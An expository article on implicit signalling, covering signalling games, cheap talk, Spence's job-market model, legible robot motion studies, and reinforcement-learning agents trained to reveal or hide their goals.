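# Signalling intentions through behaviour, and when the signal is unwanted

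## How an action can carry a message

Implicit signalling means conveying information through an action that also has another purpose, without a separate message. For example, a walker who moves to the left of a narrow path avoids a collision and also shows an oncoming walker which side to take. The agent who acts is the sender, and the agent who draws an inference from the action is the observer. The sender knows something the observer does not, such as where it is heading or how much it is willing to pay. Game theorists call this private fact the sender's type.

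An action can reveal someone's intention to observers they would rather not inform. When a footballer runs towards the near post, a teammate can infer where the runner is heading and cross the ball there, but a defender can make the same inference and get there first. Whether the runner should want to be understood depends on who is watching and what they will do next.

### Whether the sender has to mean it

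Robotics papers still quote two definitions from *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005). Under these definitions, communication is explicit when the sender has the goal of sharing specific information, as when a robot nods to answer a question. It is implicit when the information is inherent in the behaviour and the sender does not deliberately communicate it, as when a person follows a robot's gaze and learns what it is attending to.

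One experiment tested the value of implicit communication with a humanoid robot called Leonardo. People taught it the names of three buttons and then told it to switch them all on. For nine people, the robot's gaze followed their pointing hand and it shrugged when it couldn't parse their speech. For another nine, it looked straight ahead until it was about to press or point at something, and it showed what it had understood only when asked. The task took 101 seconds on average with the extra cues and 175 seconds without them. Most of the difference came from sessions with many errors. In sessions with at most one error, the task took 64 seconds with the cues and 82 without; in those with more than four, it took 118 and 401. With the cues, people could see at once when the robot had missed a gesture, because its eyes didn't move.

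Engineers added the shrug to tell the person about a problem, which seems more like explicit communication than implicit. This weakens the comparison a little, because gaze alone may not account for the time saved.

Intention is a hard test to apply, even to people. Campos and Adorno (2024) point out in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* that someone who knows that others are watching may smile more broadly. The smile is then partly a display. They instead define communication as explicit if the observer can interpret it directly, and implicit if it takes a more subjective inference. They also ran two newer experiments, one with a virtual agent and one with a humanoid robot. Adding implicit cues to explicit ones did not change how long the task took in either experiment, and it affected the number of errors only when the task was harder. People did find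 the agents more transparent and more sociable with the added cues. The most likely reason these results differ from Leonardo's is that reading a partner's gaze saves time when there are misunderstandings to catch, and Leonardo produced many.

With machines, it is also unclear whose intention counts. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023), a typology of robot communication, treats the roboticist's intention as the one that counts, and separates implicit signals that the designer intended from those the designer did not. But some robots' behaviour comes from training or simulated evolution rather than from a designer. For such cases, de Greeff and Nolfi (2010), in *Evolution of Implicit and Explicit Communication in Mobile Robots*, define an implicit signal without reference to intention, as one that arises from an agent's physical position and that other agents detect.

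Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, adopted this definition to avoid ascribing human-like mental states to software. In their simulation, three pursuers with no channel for messages chase a faster evader. Each sees where the others are and picks a heading. After training, the pursuers could catch an evader that moved at twice their speed. Pursuers trained in the same way, but with teammates hidden from view, failed even at 80% of the evader's speed. This is good evidence that the pursuers used one another's positions. Grupen and colleagues also measured how far one pursuer's move predicted the next move of another, and found up to 0.375 bits per time-step, against at most 0.15 for the rival strategies. This result is weaker evidence, since the measure rose slightly at low speeds even for pursuers whose program ignored teammates, presumably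 because all of them were reacting to the same evader.

Biologists distinguish signals from cues, which is the difference that intention was supposed to mark. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) use "signal" for a trait that selection has shaped to regulate what others learn, and "cue" for information that an animal gives away by accident. Their experiment shows a cue turning into a signal. Simulated robots in groups of ten searched an arena for food and could flash a blue light. At first the experimenters made the robots flash at random, regardless of what they had found. But robots that found the food stayed there, so light accumulated around them, and within about ten generations of selection the others had evolved to steer towards the light.

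Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so revealing the food's location put a robot at a disadvantage. When the experimenters let the flashing evolve, the information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell steeply, as robots that stayed dark near food outcompeted the rest, but it never reached zero in 500 generations. As the light became less informative, the other robots responded less to it, so flashing near food did less harm to the robot that flashed. By the end, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

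So an action can convey information without the sender intending it, as long as the sender's type affects what the sender does and the observer knows, or has learned, how. Implicit signalling covers both cues and signals, since the observer reasons about them in the same way. The distinction matters for predicting the sender. If an action is only a cue, the sender will keep doing it whoever is watching. If the sender or its designer takes the observer into account, or selection favours actions for their effect on the observer, the action may change, and the observer has to allow for that.

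### The steps of a signalling game

Game theorists model this mutual allowance as a signalling game, which runs as follows.

1. Chance picks the sender's type. Both players know the probability of each type, which is the observer's prior, but only the sender learns the outcome.
2. The sender chooses an action.
3. The observer sees the action and revises the prior into a posterior.
4. The observer responds.
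5. Each player receives a payoff, which may depend on the type, the action and the response.

Bayes' rule governs the revision in step 3. For a type $t$ and an action $a$,

$$P(t \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid t)\,P(t)}{\sum_{t'} P(a \mid t')\,P(t')}.$$

The observer multiplies each type's prior probability by the probability that this type would take the action, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

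Suppose an agent is heading for A, on the left, or B, on the right, with probability 1/2 each. An agent bound for A always veers left early on. An agent bound for B veers left a quarter of the time and right otherwise. An observer who knows these habits and sees a left turn puts the probability of A at

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14} = 0.8.$$

After a right turn, the observer is certain of B. This behaviour is partly revealing because the two types act differently only some of the time. If agents bound for A always went left and agents bound for B always went right, the behaviour would be separating, and the observer would know the goal after one turn. If both always went left, it would be pooling, and the posterior would equal the prior. Roboticists call motion legible when an observer can infer the true goal from it early and with confidence, which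 means that it separates the types quickly. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

How much an action discloses about an agent's goal can be measured. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), a paper on robots that carry objects with people, traces implicit communication to conversational implicature, the study of what speakers convey beyond their literal words. It describes earlier work that treats such communication as reducing the entropy of a probability distribution over goals, where entropy is uncertainty measured in bits. The observer in the example starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A left turn, which happens five times in eight, leaves 0.72 bits, and a right turn leaves none. On average, a turn discloses about 0.55 bits.

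All this takes the sender's habits as given. But a sender who cares about the response may change them, and an observer who expects the change will read the action differently. This adjustment stops in what game theorists call a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. There, no type of sender can do better with another action given how the observer responds, the observer cannot do better with another response given the posterior, and the posterior follows by Bayes' rule from the sender's actual behaviour.

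Signalling games usually have many equilibria. Bayes' rule gives no answer for an action that no type takes, because the fraction becomes zero over zero, so the theory lets the observer believe anything after seeing such an action. Different beliefs about these unused actions support different equilibria. A standard model of the job market has a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling equilibria and some partly revealing ones, so sharp predictions need a further criterion for choosing among them (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024).

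### Why the observer should believe it

The easiest case is one in which both sides want the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis first analysed it in *Convention* (1969), using the example of a sexton who hangs lanterns in a church tower to warn of British troops, one if they come by land and two if by sea. The sexton wants the defenders to know the truth, so they have no reason to doubt him. Two lanterns do not resemble the sea, and the opposite code would have worked equally well. A convention is a shared rule of this sort, which gives an action a meaning it would not have from its effects alone. Conventions can arise without anyone agreeing to them. CORDIS's *Robots provide clues to evolution of communication* describes colonies of closely related robots that evolved to light up, some colonies near food and others near poison. Once a colony had one system, it tended to keep it.

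A sender and an observer often share only some of their interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much a better-informed sender will then reveal. Their model became the standard one for cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on either side's payoff. They found that the sender names only a range in which the truth lies, and that the observer does better as the two sides' preferences grow closer.

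A simple example shows why the sender stays vague. Suppose the truth is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The observer picks a number and wants to match the truth, while the sender wants the pick to be 0.1 above it. If the observer took exact reports at face value, the sender would inflate each one by 0.1, so exact reports are not credible. But the sender can credibly report whether the truth is below or above 0.3. The observer then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose truth is exactly 0.3 wants a pick of 0.4 and is indifferent between the two, since each misses by 0.25. Below the cutoff the sender prefers the low pick, and above it the high one, so the report is honest. If the sender's bias grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and no message is credible.

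Actions, unlike talk, usually take effort or money, which can make a message credible even when the sender and receiver have different interests. The classic model is in the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where some workers produce 1, others produce 2, and employers cannot see which applicants are which. Education adds nothing to output, but $y$ units of it cost the less productive worker $y$ and the more productive one only $y/2$. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies enough to earn the higher wage nets $2 - y^*$, which is worse than 1 if $y^*$ is above 1. A more productive worker nets $2 - y^*/2$, which is better than 1 if $y^*$ is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the workers, and each new round of hiring confirms the employers' belief that education indicates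 productivity.

An employer can learn something from a diploma only because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost both the same, either both would study or neither would, however high the cost. Spence adds that the applicant "need not think of himself as signaling", since he only has to respond to the wages on offer.

His model also shows that an informative signal can be wasteful. If half the workers belong to each group and nobody studies, everyone earns the average output of 1.5. In the separating equilibrium, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Everybody is worse off, but no single worker can do better by acting differently. More productive workers can gain when they are a minority. If they make up 30% of the population, the wage without signalling is 1.3, and at an education threshold of 1.1 they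 keep 1.45. The model also has pooling equilibria. With equal groups, for example, employers might pay 1.5 to anyone who reaches some threshold below 0.5, and 1 to anyone who does not. Everyone then studies, and employers learn nothing about who is more productive.

Spence remarks that if education raised output enough, everyone would want a lot of it and it might stop distinguishing anyone. The same applies to an action, such as a purchase, that is so useful in itself that every type of agent would take it.

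### One path, watched by a friend or by a rival

The agent described earlier is heading for A or B, each with probability 1/2. It can turn early in either direction, which lowers its payoff by 1, or go straight for as long as possible, which doesn't. The observer then guesses the goal. A correct guess raises the agent's payoff by 4 if the observer is a friend, who can come and help, and lowers it by 4 if the observer is a rival. A wrong guess changes nothing. The table gives the agent's average payoff when the observer assumes that an early turn points to the goal and guesses at random if there is no early turn.

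| The agent | Trusting friend | Trusting rival |
|---|---|---|
| turns towards its goal | 4 − 1 = 3 | −4 − 1 = −5 |
| goes straight | ½ × 4 = 2 | ½ × (−4) = −2 |
| turns away from its goal | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

When the observer is a friend, the agent does best to turn truthfully. The turn raises the friend's chance of guessing correctly from one half to certainty. The agent gains 2 from this and loses 1 by turning. The friend's trust is justified, so this is a separating equilibrium. An honest agent loses no less by turning than a lying one does, so Spence's filter plays no part here, and the agent is honest because it wants the friend to know.

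Honest turning is not the only equilibrium, even between friends. If the friend ignores turns, a turn yields 2 − 1 = 1 and going straight yields 2, so the agent always goes straight and the friend never sees a turn. The two also do better than with honest turning if they agree that going straight means A. An agent bound for A then avoids the deduction of 1 for turning and receives 4, while an agent bound for B turns and receives 3, so the average rises from 3 to 3.5. Going straight now carries as much information as turning, but only to someone who knows the agreement.

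If a rival assumes the agent will turn toward its goal, the agent does best to turn away from it. Turning away yields −1, compared with −2 for going straight and −5 for turning toward the goal. A rival who notices this will start to guess the opposite of what the turn suggests. The agent then does better to turn toward its goal, until the rival notices that too.

Mixing true and false turns does not help the agent against a rival who responds well. Such a rival can always guess right half the time by ignoring the turns and tossing a coin, so an agent that turns with probability $t$ averages at best $-2 - t$. An agent that always goes straight averages −2 whatever the rival guesses, because a guess that is right for one goal is wrong for the other. In every equilibrium, therefore, the agent goes straight and the rival learns nothing from its path. The agent can get −1 only against a rival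 who has not yet understood the game. Real observers may take a while to understand it, and the agent gains by deceiving them until they do.

Increasing the penalty for lying does not make the agent honest either. Suppose a false turn lowers the agent's payoff by 3 because the agent has to double back. Lying to a trusting rival now yields −3, worse than going straight. The rival could safely believe any turn it saw, but the agent would not make one. A penalty can deter a false signal, but it gives the agent no reason to send a true one to someone who will use it against the agent.

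Four questions come out of this example, and they apply wherever someone might read an agent's behaviour.

When a rival replaced the friend as observer, the truthful turn went from the best choice to the worst, even though the agent, the goals and the penalty for turning stayed the same.

The sender's and the observer's interests in the information can differ, as they do with the rival. In Spence's job market, if the groups are equal in size, every worker would prefer that nobody signalled.

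If agents simply turn towards their goals, any observer can read a turn towards A, but only the parties to an agreement can know that a straight path means A. An observer who is wrong about the sender's habits will confidently draw the wrong conclusion. *Beyond Self-Talk*, a 2025 survey of systems built from several language models, warns of this kind of misjudgement and over-interpretation when such agents read one another's behaviour.

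The agent needs to know whether it would gain more than it loses by making the turn. When the gain is a friend's help, this holds for any loss below 2. The observer needs to know whether an agent with the other goal could also have gained more than it lost by making the same turn.

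## A robot arm reaching for one of two cups

A robot arm starts reaching for one of two cups that stand close together on a table. A person working alongside it has to prepare for whichever cup it takes, so it helps to know its choice early. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa described this situation mathematically, and much of the later research on readable robot behaviour builds on their formulas.

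*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) starts from two inferences people make about each other. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee, and someone who already knows the colleague wants coffee expects to see beans go into the grinder. Motion is legible if it helps an observer infer the goal, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

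Behaviour can be what an observer expects and still be hard to interpret. People write more clearly than usual when somebody else has to read the result, but in a diary they fall back on habit. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl, even if it was hard to read. A direct reach for one of two neighbouring cups is a bit like the scrawl. An observer who knew the goal would expect exactly that movement, but early in the reach the hand is moving towards both cups, so an observer who didn't know the goal couldn't yet tell which cup the arm was reaching for.

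### Scoring a reach

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, and represent this expectation with a cost $C$ for each path $\xi$. If the cost is length, the most predictable path to a goal is a straight line. The observer gives every path some probability, which falls exponentially as the path's cost rises: $P(\xi) \propto e^{-C[\xi]}$.

An observer who does not know the goal has to work backwards from the part of the path seen so far. Suppose the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, and let $V_G(X)$ be the cost of the cheapest path from a point $X$ to a goal $G$. Bayes' rule then gives

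$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G),$$

where $P(G)$ is the prior and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Strictly, the observer should consider every way in which the hand might finish its journey. Dragan and Srinivasa keep only the cheapest one, an approximation they justify by treating the cost as roughly quadratic.

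The formula can be explained in terms of detours. The detour for a goal is the extra cost of reaching it via the observed movement, compared with the lowest-cost path from the start. Each goal starts with a weight equal to its prior, which is divided by $e$ (about 2.7) for every unit of detour. The goal's probability is its resulting weight divided by the total for all goals.

Suppose the hand starts at (0,0), cup A is at (3,4) and cup B is at (−3,4). Both cups are 5 units away and equally likely to be the target. Each path is scored by its length, and lower scores are better. The table compares three ways the hand could move during its first 2 units of travel.

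| First 2 units | Hand is now at | Detour if bound for A | Detour if bound for B | Probability of A | Whole path to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight up | (0, 2) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 5.61 |
| directly towards A | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 5 |
| sideways | (2, 0) | 1.12 | 3.40 | 0.91 | 6.12 |

Starting sideways is a detour on the way to A but a much larger detour on the way to B, and the observer's answer depends only on the difference between the two detours. That difference is 1.84 for the direct start and 2.28 for the sideways one. The direct start removes 0.42 of the observer's 1 bit of uncertainty, and the sideways start removes 0.55. However, the sideways path is longer and less predictable, since an observer who knew the goal would have thought it only a third as likely as the straight line.

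To score a whole reach, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over time:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger early in the movement, when the information is most useful. A simple choice is the time remaining, $T - t$, for a reach that lasts $T$. If both reaches take the same time, each at a steady speed, the straight line to A scores about 0.77 and the route through (2,0) about 0.83.

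A planner can use the score to design a movement by starting with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score. The resulting path bulges away from the other cup, and the bulge grows as the cups get closer together. Animators call this exaggeration, one of the twelve principles of animation, but nobody programmed it into the planner. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row, the straight path is the most legible, because leaning to either side would suggest a different cup. To make the goal clear, the planner may steer the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect.

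The observer in these formulas assumes the robot is trying to be efficient and doesn't consider that it might be trying to be understood. This makes the calculation simpler than a signalling game, in which each side takes the other's reasoning into account. An observer who knew that the robot always started with a small move to the right for A and to the left for B would be sure of the goal after a centimetre. The robot has to exaggerate because it can't rely on such an agreement.

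### Where exaggeration stops helping

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether real observers resemble the observer assumed in the formulas. They recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Each reach was either the more predictable or the more legible one according to the formulas.

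One group of viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. Their scores, which rewarded correct and early answers, averaged 6.75 for the legible reaches and 5.73 for the predictable ones. Random guessing would score 2.5. Another group imagined the reach they expected, watched a video and rated the match from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 0.8 points higher for the predictable reaches. Both differences were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between people.

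HERB was an exception, because viewers found its legible reach at least as close to their expectations as its predictable one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was too big to pass the other object, so it would come in from the side. Another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formulas require a cost function that captures what the observer expects, but these people expected different things. The evidence is uncertain even for the human character. Dragan and Srinivasa count it as a success, but they report a p-value of 0.28, which would not support that unless it is a misprint.

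Another problem is that the legibility score can reward ever more extreme movements. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) use a cost function that penalises speed. With this function and two goals, the planner can keep widening the bulge without limit. They therefore cap the cost of the path, so that the planner searches for the most legible movement among those that are not too surprising.

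To find out where the cap should be, the researchers showed people a dot moving along one of seven paths and collected 297 usable responses. One path was the most predictable, and the others had caps that doubled from 10 up to 320. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was easier to read than the predictable one. The score was highest at 40 and didn't fall significantly at higher caps, although the researchers had expected it to. With very high caps, most viewers answered at the very start, so their answers couldn't show whether the middle of the movement was confusing.

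In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. They did better with a cap of 40 than with the predictable path or a cap of 320. At 320 they were also more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The evidence that exaggeration can backfire comes mainly from this study, which used only one animated dot. The value of 40 applies only to that scene because it depends on the scene's distances and timing.

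*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for the backfiring. It adds an unknown model to the observer's hypotheses, to represent the possibility that the robot is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. This hypothesis has a low prior, and every behaviour is equally likely under it. Strange behaviour is unlikely under the familiar hypotheses, so seeing it makes the observer give more weight to the unknown one. The paper calls behaviour explicable to the extent that the observer can account for it with the familiar hypotheses.

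The same addition works in the cup example. Suppose each cup starts with a weight of 1, and "something else" has a weight of 0.02 that stays the same however the hand moves. The hand now moves sideways for some distance before turning towards A.

| Distance moved sideways | Whole path to A | Probability of A, cups only | Probability of A, with "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
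| 2 | 6.12 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 9.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

More exaggeration always helps if the observer considers only the cups. If the observer can also suspect something else, the probability of A peaks between 2 and 3 units and then falls sharply. Allowing for "something else" also removes most of the benefit of mild exaggeration. After 2 units of travel, the sideways start gives 0.86 and the direct start 0.85. If the probability of "something else" begins at 0.05 instead of 0.02, the direct start does better, with 0.83 against 0.80. So the right amount of exaggeration depends on how readily the observer suspects a fault, which a designer may find hard to know in advance.

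Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people who know a robot is trying to be legible may tolerate odder movements. But the robot would then have to reason about what people think it is trying to convey, which their framework leaves out. The framework also doesn't specify what the new hypothesis will be. *Communicative Robot Signals* gives the example of Cozmo, a small robot. Its designers gave it a movement to show that it had finished waiting for a fist bump, but people thought the robot was sad.

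### Making tea with the robot

Working next to a moving arm is harder than watching a video of one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Each person worked with three kinds of motion. The legible and predictable kinds came from the formulas above. The third kind, functional motion, only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and it often twisted on the way.

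The researchers measured how long people took to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. When the cups were close together, people took 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because the direct reach was already clear. The formulas predict this pattern.

The time saved did not clearly carry over to the whole task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Video showed some participants guessing the cup early and then looking back at the robot to check. They may have needed more practice before trusting their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall, but ratings of trust, safety and fluency did not differ significantly between the two kinds of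 motion.

Functional motion did much worse than either of the other two kinds of motion. One person cried "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up. Part of that gap came from the study's design, because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and picked the least legible. They wanted to include cases in which a robot accidentally misleads people, and some participants said the robot had tricked them.

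People also said that they would have expected the legible motion, and they rated it slightly more predictable than the motion planned to be predictable, even though the robot had moved predictably in the practice round. Some called the legible motion direct or efficient, although its path was longer. Ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91, but this overstates how much people confused the two, because it includes the functional motion, which they rated low on both.

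Dragan and colleagues think that people rationalised, so that a movement that had made their job easier came to seem natural. To check, they asked 16 people online, who had no goal to guess, to imagine the reach they expected and then choose between videos of the two motions. About 70% chose the predictable motion. The explanation is plausible, but the first group had also worked beside a real robot, while the online group had watched a screen. If people do come to expect whatever has been useful to them, a legible robot could become more predictable with use. The researchers list this as a question for later work.

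None of these experiments compared legible motion with having the robot announce which cup it will pick up. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives reasons why an announcement may be unsuitable: someone has to decide what the robot should say and when, the message may arrive late, and a sensor may fail. These reasons apply to some workplaces more than others, and in a quiet room with one partner, saying the cup's colour might well work better than any movement.

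### Carrying a stick past an obstacle

The tea robot followed a fixed plan and ignored what the person did. When two partners carry something together, each both acts and observes. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* gives the example of two people carrying a table, where one pushes it in a certain direction to show the other where to put it down.

In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis studied a robot and a person who each held one end of a 91-centimetre stick. They had to carry it to a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle of the floor. They could pass equally well on the left or the right, provided both chose the same side, but they could not send each other messages.

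The robot estimated which side of the obstacle it and the person would pass on. It first calculated a prior from the position of the stick. Let $w$ be the fraction of a full turn that the stick has made around the obstacle, with movement towards passing on the right counted as positive. The prior probability of passing on the right is $0.5 + 2w$, kept between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after an eighth of a turn and 1 after a quarter, when the stick has passed the obstacle. The robot then used Bayes' rule to update this estimate from its own and the person's velocities.

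The robot chose its next movement based on progress towards the goal, distance from the obstacle, and the entropy of the estimate, which is 1 bit when the estimate is 0.5 and 0.81 bits when it is 0.75. Because higher entropy counted against a movement, the robot could favour a longer path if that path reduced uncertainty about the side sooner.

Twenty-four people each carried the stick three times with this controller, three times with the same controller minus the entropy term, and three times with a planner trained on human demonstrations. They succeeded in 71 of 72 attempts with the full controller, 64 without the entropy term, and 37 with the trained planner. The trained planner is a weak comparison because it sometimes produced impossible orientations for the stick, and the researchers had to discard that part of its output. The controller without the entropy term is a fairer comparison.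 The full controller had seven more successes, but the researchers report no significance test for the difference. People's ratings differed more clearly. They gave the full controller 5.73 for fluency on a seven-point scale and the version without entropy 4.64, and they also rated the full controller as more competent.

The recorded movements suggest why. With the entropy term, the pairs swung wide early and passed the obstacle on the left about as often as on the right. Without it, the robot tended to head straight for the goal, and sometimes tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from its partner. The wide paths took no longer on average (28.5 seconds against 28.9), but only because the robot without the entropy term slowed almost to a stop near the obstacle. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, which gave people plenty of time to correct a misunderstanding,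 so the results may differ at walking speed.

The robot with the stick had no hidden goal and no initial preference for either side, so the person had nothing to discover until one of them began to move. Swinging left showed a preference for the left, but it also dragged the stick to a place from which passing on the left was easier. Some of the improvement may therefore come from committing the pair to a side rather than from communication, since even a blindfolded partner would have felt the pull. The experiment cannot separate these effects because the same movement produced both.

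### Whether these are special cases of implicit signalling

Knepper, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Communication in a Joint Action*, proposed a general account of implicit communication that is supposed to cover legibility. Knepper's slides, *Informal Specification in Human-Robot Teams*, describe it as two translations. One partner turns a privately known fact into an action, and the other turns the action back into the fact, which then becomes common ground. Yang and Mavrogiannis treat legibility as one instance of implicit communication and credit Knepper and colleagues with its entropy measure.

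The legible reach fits this account well. The fact being signalled is which cup the robot wants, and the robot reveals it with the same movement that fetches the cup. In the example, 5 units of travel are enough to get the cup, and the robot adds another 1.12 to make its goal clearer to the observer. In these formulas, legible motion only partly distinguishes a robot that wants one cup from a robot that wants the other, since a probability of 0.91 still leaves the observer some doubt.

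A misleading movement can lower entropy and still get a poor legibility score, because the score counts only the probability that the observer gives to the true goal. If the robot is reaching for cup A, an observer who gives cup B a probability of 0.91 is as certain as one who gives cup A 0.91, but is wrong. The stick-carrying robot could use entropy alone because neither side was the wrong answer.

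The argument also applies to behaviour other than hand movements. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) gives the example of a person who collects all the pieces for a frame before assembling it, which reveals more about the aim than fetching each piece as needed. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply the idea to plans made of separate actions and generally find that more legible plans are less efficient. Some tasks leave little room for a more legible plan because few plans would reach the goal.

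Researchers use "predictable" in two ways. Dragan and Srinivasa mean that a movement matches what the observer expects, given the goal. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Explicability?*, call that explicability, and reserve "predictable" for behaviour whose remaining steps are easy to foresee. One of their examples is a robot that moves on a grid and cannot go backwards. If several equally short routes lead to the goal, each is explicable, but an observer can't tell which one the robot will take. If the robot enters a roundabout route with only one way to continue, the observer can foresee every remaining step and still wonder why it went that way.

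Sreedharan and colleagues calculate explicability, legibility and predictability from one set of probabilities, which the observer updates after seeing the first part of a behaviour. Explicability is the probability that one of the observer's familiar hypotheses is correct. Legibility is the probability of the true value of some property of the robot, such as its goal. Predictability is the probability of the steps that the robot will take next. For example, an office robot may be delivering coffee or mail. If it enters a corridor that it would follow on either errand, a person nearby can predict where it will go but can't tell what it is delivering, so its behaviour is predictable but its goal is not legible.

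This is enough for predictable behaviour, meaning behaviour whose next steps can be foreseen, to count as implicit signalling. The robot knows its next steps and the observer doesn't, so those steps can serve as the robot's type. Knowing them can also be more useful than knowing the goal. Someone carrying a tray down the same corridor needs to know where the robot will be and has little use for knowing about the mail.

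The case is weaker for a predictable reach in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense, which is the reach that an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Such an observer learns little from seeing it. If they thought the movement 90% likely, they gain only 0.15 bits, though seeing it also lowers the probability of "something else" and so reassures them that nothing unusual is going on. An observer who does not know the goal may learn a lot from a predictable reach, or nothing. In the example, the straight line to A raised the probability of A to 0.86. But if a wall with a single gap at (0,2) stood across the table, the shortest path to either cup would start straight up, and the probability would stay at 0.50 until the hand reached the gap.

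One may also object that behaviour can be predictable without being chosen for an observer. A robot working alone at night takes the shortest path because it is short. A guard who looks in may be able to guess where the robot is going, but the robot is hardly sending a message. Biologists would call the path a cue, because the robot would take it even if nobody were there.

How much this matters depends on the definition of implicit communication. Breazeal and colleagues call communication implicit when it is not deliberate, which includes the night robot but excludes the legible reach, because a planner designs the reach to share a specific fact. De Greeff and Nolfi's definition leaves intention out, so both count. The broad use of "implicit signalling" covers cues as well as signals, so it also includes both whenever the observer learns something.

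Under a narrower use, limited to behaviour chosen for its effect on an observer, predictable behaviour qualifies when the robot would have acted differently unobserved. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot whose arm sticks out and might hit a wall, so a detour suits it better than the straight path. An observer who doesn't know about the arm expects the straight path, and a robot that takes it risks a collision to meet that expectation. Persiani and Hellström similarly say that efficient behaviour is predictable only if the observer expects efficient actions.

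Sreedharan and colleagues describe legible behaviour as communicating the robot's model and explicable behaviour as following the model the observer already has. They find predictability harder to classify, because a robot that does the expected thing now may have acted earlier to narrow what people would expect. They also note that a robot that follows a false expectation helps to sustain it, which they compare to a white lie. For example, the robot with the protruding arm doesn't surprise its observer, so the observer has no reason to learn about the arm.

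## Two learning agents and a goal only one of them knows

The planner for the robot arm needs a formula for what its observer expects, and such a formula is easy to get wrong. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, tried to do without one. They trained a software agent to disclose or hide its goal without describing its observer to it or letting the two meet during training.

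They call the two agents Alice and Bob. At the start of each round, chance picks a goal, which Alice learns and Bob has to infer by watching her. Both learn by reinforcement learning, which means that they try actions and gradually shift towards those that bring more reward. Alice first trains alone, to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \beta I,$$

where $I$ measures how much her behaviour discloses about the goal. If the coefficient $\beta$ is positive, she learns to disclose the goal, and if it is negative, she learns to hide it. The size of $\beta$ determines how much reward she will give up to do so. The extra term stands in for the effect that Bob will have on her reward later. In a race that only the first to arrive can win, she should do better by hiding the goal, and if the two share their rewards, she should do better by disclosing it.

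### Measuring what an action gives away

Alice's policy $\pi_g(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ when her goal is $g$. Someone who doesn't know the goal can only expect the average of her policies,

$$\pi_0(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(g)\,\pi_g(a \mid s).$$

Strouse and colleagues compare this average to a habit, meaning what Alice would do if she didn't know the goal either.

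By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies the probability of $g$ by $\pi_g(a \mid s)/\pi_0(a \mid s)$. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the evidence for $g$ in bits. Averaging it over the actions that Alice takes when her goal is $g$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_g \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_g(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi_g(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

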